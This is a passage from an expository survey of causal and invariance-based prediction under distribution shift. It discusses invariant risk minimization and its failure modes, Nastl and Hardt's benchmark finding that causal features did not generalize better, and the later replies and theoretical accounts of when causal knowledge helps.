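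The guarantee is that the permitted set contains the correct next token with a chosen probability, provided that the calibration examples and new prompts are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. This doesn't require faithfulness or the absence of latent confounders. But the output could still change if the masked words were different, because the blend may give weight to the original prompt. If the blend used only the masked version, the output could depend on the masked words only through the number of mask tokens, which matches the length of what they replace. Other clues, such as a school or a neighborhood, would remain unless the system detected and masked them too. The guarantee also applies to only one step at a time. Under the simple bound that adds up the risks, the limit at each step would have to be 0.05% to keep the total chance of an error over 100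 tokens below 5%.

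## Do causal features and invariance do better on new data?

Nobody can observe the same person as a member of two groups, so counterfactual fairness is hard to test directly. Robustness is easier to test, because researchers can train a predictor in one setting and measure its accuracy in another. If the worst-case argument for direct causes matters in practice, predictors built on causal structure should lose less accuracy than ordinary predictors when the setting changes, but in the largest comparison so far they did not.

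### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of recorded variables, which makes little sense for images, where the individual pixels are not meaningful causes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that learns its own features. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e, the method minimises

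Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier for the features Φ in every training environment.

Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's. The best weight on a green background then differs between the countries, so a network that keeps the background as a feature violates the condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a linear example with the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, in which the noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ because the spread of the errors differs between environments, but invariant risk minimization accepts it because the average of Y for a given X₁ stays the same.

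The condition is hard to enforce, since every check requires finding the best classifier again. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }.

The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

The best-known test is the coloured-digits task, which Jalaldoust and colleagues later used for their bounds. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the full setup. The researchers flip 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A classifier that follows colour therefore does better in training than one that follows shape, and far worse in the test.

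Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, ordinary training relies on colour, while both forms of invariant risk minimization ignore it. When they trained neural networks on the images, IRMv1 also had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the IRMv1 network that best met the training objective did worse in the test than a model that always predicts zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown shift cannot do.

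### A penalty that misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. Code the label, shape and colour as 1 or −1. Consider predictors that output a × shape when shape and colour agree, and b × shape when they disagree. If colour disagrees with the label with probability β, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero for squared loss when

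a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. There are four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another, a = b = 0.8, ignores colour. The predictions of the other two, (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96), depend on colour.

Proposition 5 in the paper states that any two distinct environments of this kind determine the complete set of solutions. Further environments therefore cannot eliminate the unwanted ones. With a very large λ, the practical method picks the solution with the lowest training loss:

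| Method | a | b | Loss in the two training environments | Loss when β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1, the practical method, relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. All three predictors choose the label by shape, so each is right 90% of the time, but relying on colour makes their confidence less accurate. In neural networks trained on a matching version of the images, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

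The full condition can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the method chooses the second predictor, which is worse wherever θ is positive. By Proposition 6, almost any two training environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors in this family, so the mistake comes from choosing between them by training loss.

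### How many environments are enough?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how many environments the full method needs, given unlimited data from each. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. Invariant features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on y in the same way in every environment. Another d features, called environmental, are normally distributed around y·μₑ, where μₑ changes between environments. The input is a mixture of all these features.

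Theorem 5.1 covers linear mixtures and linear representations. With more than d training environments, every representation that meets the condition and has a nonzero classifier does not use the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so the method selects it over that predictor.

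In this example, one invariant feature has mean y, where y is the label, and two environmental features have means y·μ, where μ is (2, 0) in one environment and (0, 2) in the other. All variances are 1, and both labels are equally common. The sum of the environmental features divided by √2 has mean √2·y and variance 1 in both environments, so the best weight on it is the same in both. The table shows each predictor's accuracy.

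| Features used | Both training environments | New environment, μ = (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Environmental combination | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

Training on the new environment as well would fix the problem, because no combination of the environmental features has the same mean in all three environments. But an extra environment with means (1, 1) would not help, since the combination again has mean √2·y. An image can have thousands of environmental features, but developers rarely have thousands of environments.

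For nonlinear mixtures, Theorem 6.1 describes a representation that drops the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and keeps them everywhere else. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, with a tiny penalty. In an environment whose means are far from all the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem shows only that such a representation exists, and a training run might not find it. Still, a near-zero penalty on the training environments does not guarantee robustness outside them.

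### Sixteen prediction tasks

These failures concern methods that try to discover the stable features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, instead chose causal features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They compiled 16 tasks from tables of data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came with natural domains, such as different groups of patients. They sorted the features as follows:

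- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and respond to it.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, tuned them on data from the original domains and tested them on new domains. For predicting diabetes, they classified education and past smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal.

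In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the original and the new domains. The advantage was sometimes small. In the diabetes task, all the feature sets scored between about 82% and 84% in the new domain.

The comparison with the strictly causal features is uneven. In two hospital tasks, only five of 7,491 features qualified, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal features, of which there were 1,445 in the same two hospital tasks, allow a fairer test. If causal features were more stable, models using this larger set should have lost less accuracy in new domains than models using every feature, but in 15 tasks the losses were indistinguishable.

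Used alone, the anti-causal features (effects of the target) predicted no better than a constant guess in the original domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

Causal algorithms did no better than the hand-picked features. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, neither IRMv1 nor any of four other causal methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm in four of 14. The PC algorithm returned weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it looks more like an effect.

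Nastl and Hardt checked whether errors in their classification of features could explain the result. They trained another 468,000 models, removing causal features one at a time, adding features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set in the new domain on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause. The finding therefore does not depend on any single classification, although the checks do not cover causes that are missing from the data.

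### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the benchmark did not meet the theory's conditions. They looked at three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. Some of the largest changes were in features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

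Another possible explanation is that the theory implies stability only for the complete set of causes, not for each cause separately. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₂ is half of X₁ plus noise in one state and unrelated to X₁ in another. The slope of Y on X₁ alone is 1.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, although both features are causes and nothing is hidden. Plots of single features therefore cannot show that the full set of causes was unstable, though they do explain why discarding stable non-causal features made predictions worse.

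Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor does better after a shift. The target is y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the "causal" feature and r stands for the "non-causal" ones. The shift changes s from 1 in training to −1 in the test. But r appears in the equation that generates y, so r is also a cause, and the shift changes the mechanism of y, which the worst-case theorem doesn't allow. The simulation shows that it helps to drop a feature whose coefficient will change sign in the test, whether or not the feature is a cause.

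*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) develops the confounding explanation. In its simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but the average of a hidden confounder differs between environments, and a regression on the pooled data shows Y falling as X rises. Invariant risk minimization and two related methods learn the same wrong trend. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment to the regression corrects the sign, because the statistics partly reveal the confounder.

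Other features can reveal it too. In the earlier example of a latent confounder, X₁ = U + V and Y = X₁ + U + noise, with U unmeasured. Add a feature W = U + noise, which is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, and let all the noise terms have variance 1. If deployment changes the average of U by t, the squared errors are as follows:

| Predictor | Error in training | Added error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
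| Causal slope on X₁ | 2.00 | t² |
| Regression on X₁ | 1.50 | t²/4 |
| Regression on X₁ and W | 1.33 | t²/9 |

The non-causal feature helps both before and after the shift. If something instead sets X₁ from outside, only the causal slope's error stays bounded. Which features to use therefore depends on whether the confounder or the measured feature is likely to shift.

The slides for the ICLR 2026 version, *When Shifts Happen*, report accuracy in new domains for five methods on feature sets like those of Nastl and Hardt:

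| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

The strictly causal set does worst in every row, but the arguably causal set beats the full set in three of the five. So there is stronger evidence that using a very short list of causes hurts performance than that every extra feature helps.

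The slides also report a test of a theory that splits a predictor's information about the outcome into several terms. One term, conditional informativeness, measures how well the features predict the outcome within each environment. Each term has a "sign consistency" score, which appears to measure how often accuracy changes with the term in the direction the theory predicts. Conditional informativeness scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across the five methods, but a term for changes in the features' distribution scored only 0.19 to 0.36, so support for the theory is mixed.

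One of its theorems also looks too strong. According to the theorem, when there is hidden confounding and an arrow between X and Y, the information in the predictions equals conditional informativeness minus whatever the final prediction step loses. But suppose income and benefits both differ greatly between two states and are almost unrelated within each. Income then predicts benefits well in the pooled data, although its conditional informativeness is close to zero.

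### Causal guidance on census data

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to causal methods. The system learns a graph from the training data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Reinforcement-learning agents then transform and combine these features into new ones, and they receive a bonus for using likely causes.

Malarkkan and colleagues tested the system on US census data from the survey that also supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They tested it on shifts from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. The system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three shifts, a similar system without causal guidance did worse in the new setting than a model using the raw features.

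This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the system never has to discard a non-causal feature. The graph only influences which combinations the agents try, and validation performance can override it. The comparison shows that guided feature construction can be safer than unguided construction, but it does not test whether causal features alone predict best.

Grouping features by the learned graph improved performance by 5% to 12% over random groups of the same sizes, while grouping by correlation improved it by 2% to 6%. The graph therefore contained useful information beyond simple correlations, but it is less clear that this information was causal. The graph-learning method assumes linear effects and no latent confounders, and the census data had no known true graph to compare with the learned one. In simulations where the true graph was known, the system still beat random grouping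 by 2.4% when the learned graph was poor, so a gain of that size can occur even when many of the graph's arrows are wrong.

### When causal knowledge pays

Kostin and colleagues give a quantitative account of when an invariant predictor should win. In their main example, X₁ and X₂ cause Y, which in turn causes X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ = Y + noise
X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new setting, t is added to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared errors of predictors trained in the old setting. The last row is an addition that follows from the same equations.

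| Features | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Both effects | 3/7 + t²/49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.16 |

The predictor with all four features does better than the one with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4, and better than the one with the causes and X₄ until t reaches about 1.2. A shift of 1 equals the standard deviation of X₁. If the shifts between Nastl and Hardt's domains were mild by this standard, their result is what the theory would predict. The predictor with only the causes is never the best in this example, because X₄ is a stable effect and adding it improves the predictor at every t.

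A developer usually doesn't know t, but can use n labelled examples from the new setting to choose among M candidate predictors. As explained earlier, this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by about (log M)/n. It also assumes that the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor and that n is large enough relative to the number of features. A matching lower bound holds for two candidates whose errors differ by Δ. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then for every algorithm there is some problem of this kind where it has at least a fixed chance of an excess error of Δ/8 or more.

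The gap between using all four features and using the stable set of X₁, X₂ and X₄ is 0.056 in favour of all four at t = 1. At t = 3 it is 0.83 in favour of the stable set, so the developer needs about a fifteenth as many examples as at t = 1 to choose correctly.

The required gap also depends on the method. The general guarantee for the obvious method, picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples, requires a gap of about √((log M)/n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.17 with 16 candidates and 100 examples, compared with 0.028 for Kostin and colleagues' algorithm. Their algorithm uses half of the new examples to discard candidates that disagree too much with a regression on the new data alone. On the other half, it averages the remaining candidates, drops those far from the average, and repeats. If no candidate passes the initial check, it uses the regression instead, which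 limits the harm from bad causal knowledge.

A corollary extends the example to linear models without latent confounders. Feature sets that the graph separates from the shift keep their error, and the error of every other set grows in proportion to t². This holds for all coefficients and shift directions except a set of measure zero, so it relies on a form of faithfulness. The last row of the table is nearly an exception, because the shifts in the causes and in X₃ almost offset each other. If X₃ shifted by ⅔t instead of t, they would offset exactly. The effects-only predictor would then keep an error of 0.43 at every t and beat the stable set, as long as the shifts stayed in that proportion.

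Latent confounders limit how much causal knowledge an analyst can use. Kostin and colleagues also used gene-expression data with many unobserved influences, and invariant causal prediction accepted no set of genes. They therefore gave their algorithm all 512 possible subsets of nine genes, which used no causal knowledge. The algorithm can still choose among the subsets if the gaps are large enough, but it then relies on the new examples instead of the graph.

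### What a benchmark result can show about a graph

Suppose that a team's graph implies that X₁, X₂ and X₄ form the best stable set, and tests under large shifts agree. If the noise is Gaussian, a rival graph predicts exactly the same results. In the rival, X₁ and X₂ cause X₄, and all three cause Y:

Y = ½(X₁ + X₂ + X₄) + noise.

With suitable noise, the two graphs give the same distribution before and after every shift in the example. Benchmark results therefore cannot distinguish the graphs, even though they disagree about whether X₄ is a cause or an effect of Y. An experiment that sets X₄ directly would distinguish them. Changing X₄ would not change Y under the team's graph, but under the rival graph each one-unit increase in X₄ would raise Y by half a unit.

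Benchmark gains can also come from something outside the graph, as with the relevance training that may explain much of RRM's improvement. A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with a deliberately wrong graph, such as one with some arrows reversed, using the same amount of data and tuning. Random groups of features are a weaker control, because a wrong graph may also beat them if it groups related features together. The team can also test independences that the graph implies. In both graphs above, X₃ and X₄ should be independent given Y, so a clear dependence would be evidence against both.

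Poor benchmark results for causal predictors are equally weak evidence against the worst-case theorem, which compares predictors by their largest error over unlimited interventions on the features. A predictor that uses only causal features can do worse on every dataset in a benchmark and still have the smallest worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt accept this, and conclude that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They say it is up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods help.

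Researchers can test those assumptions directly with labelled data from both domains by fitting the relation between the target and its supposed causes separately in each domain and comparing the results. If the results differ by more than sampling error and a poor choice of model could explain, then the mechanism changed, a cause is missing or a hidden confounder shifted, and the guarantee does not apply. If the relation stays the same, the remaining question is whether deployment will bring shifts large enough to matter.

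To answer that, researchers need data in which something other than the target's own mechanism changed a lot. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system, which alters how staff record patients' data. An experimenter who controls the inputs can also alter the non-causal features by increasing amounts to find how large a shift must be before the causal predictor outperforms the one that uses all the features. A developer who expects smaller shifts than that has good reason to keep all the features.
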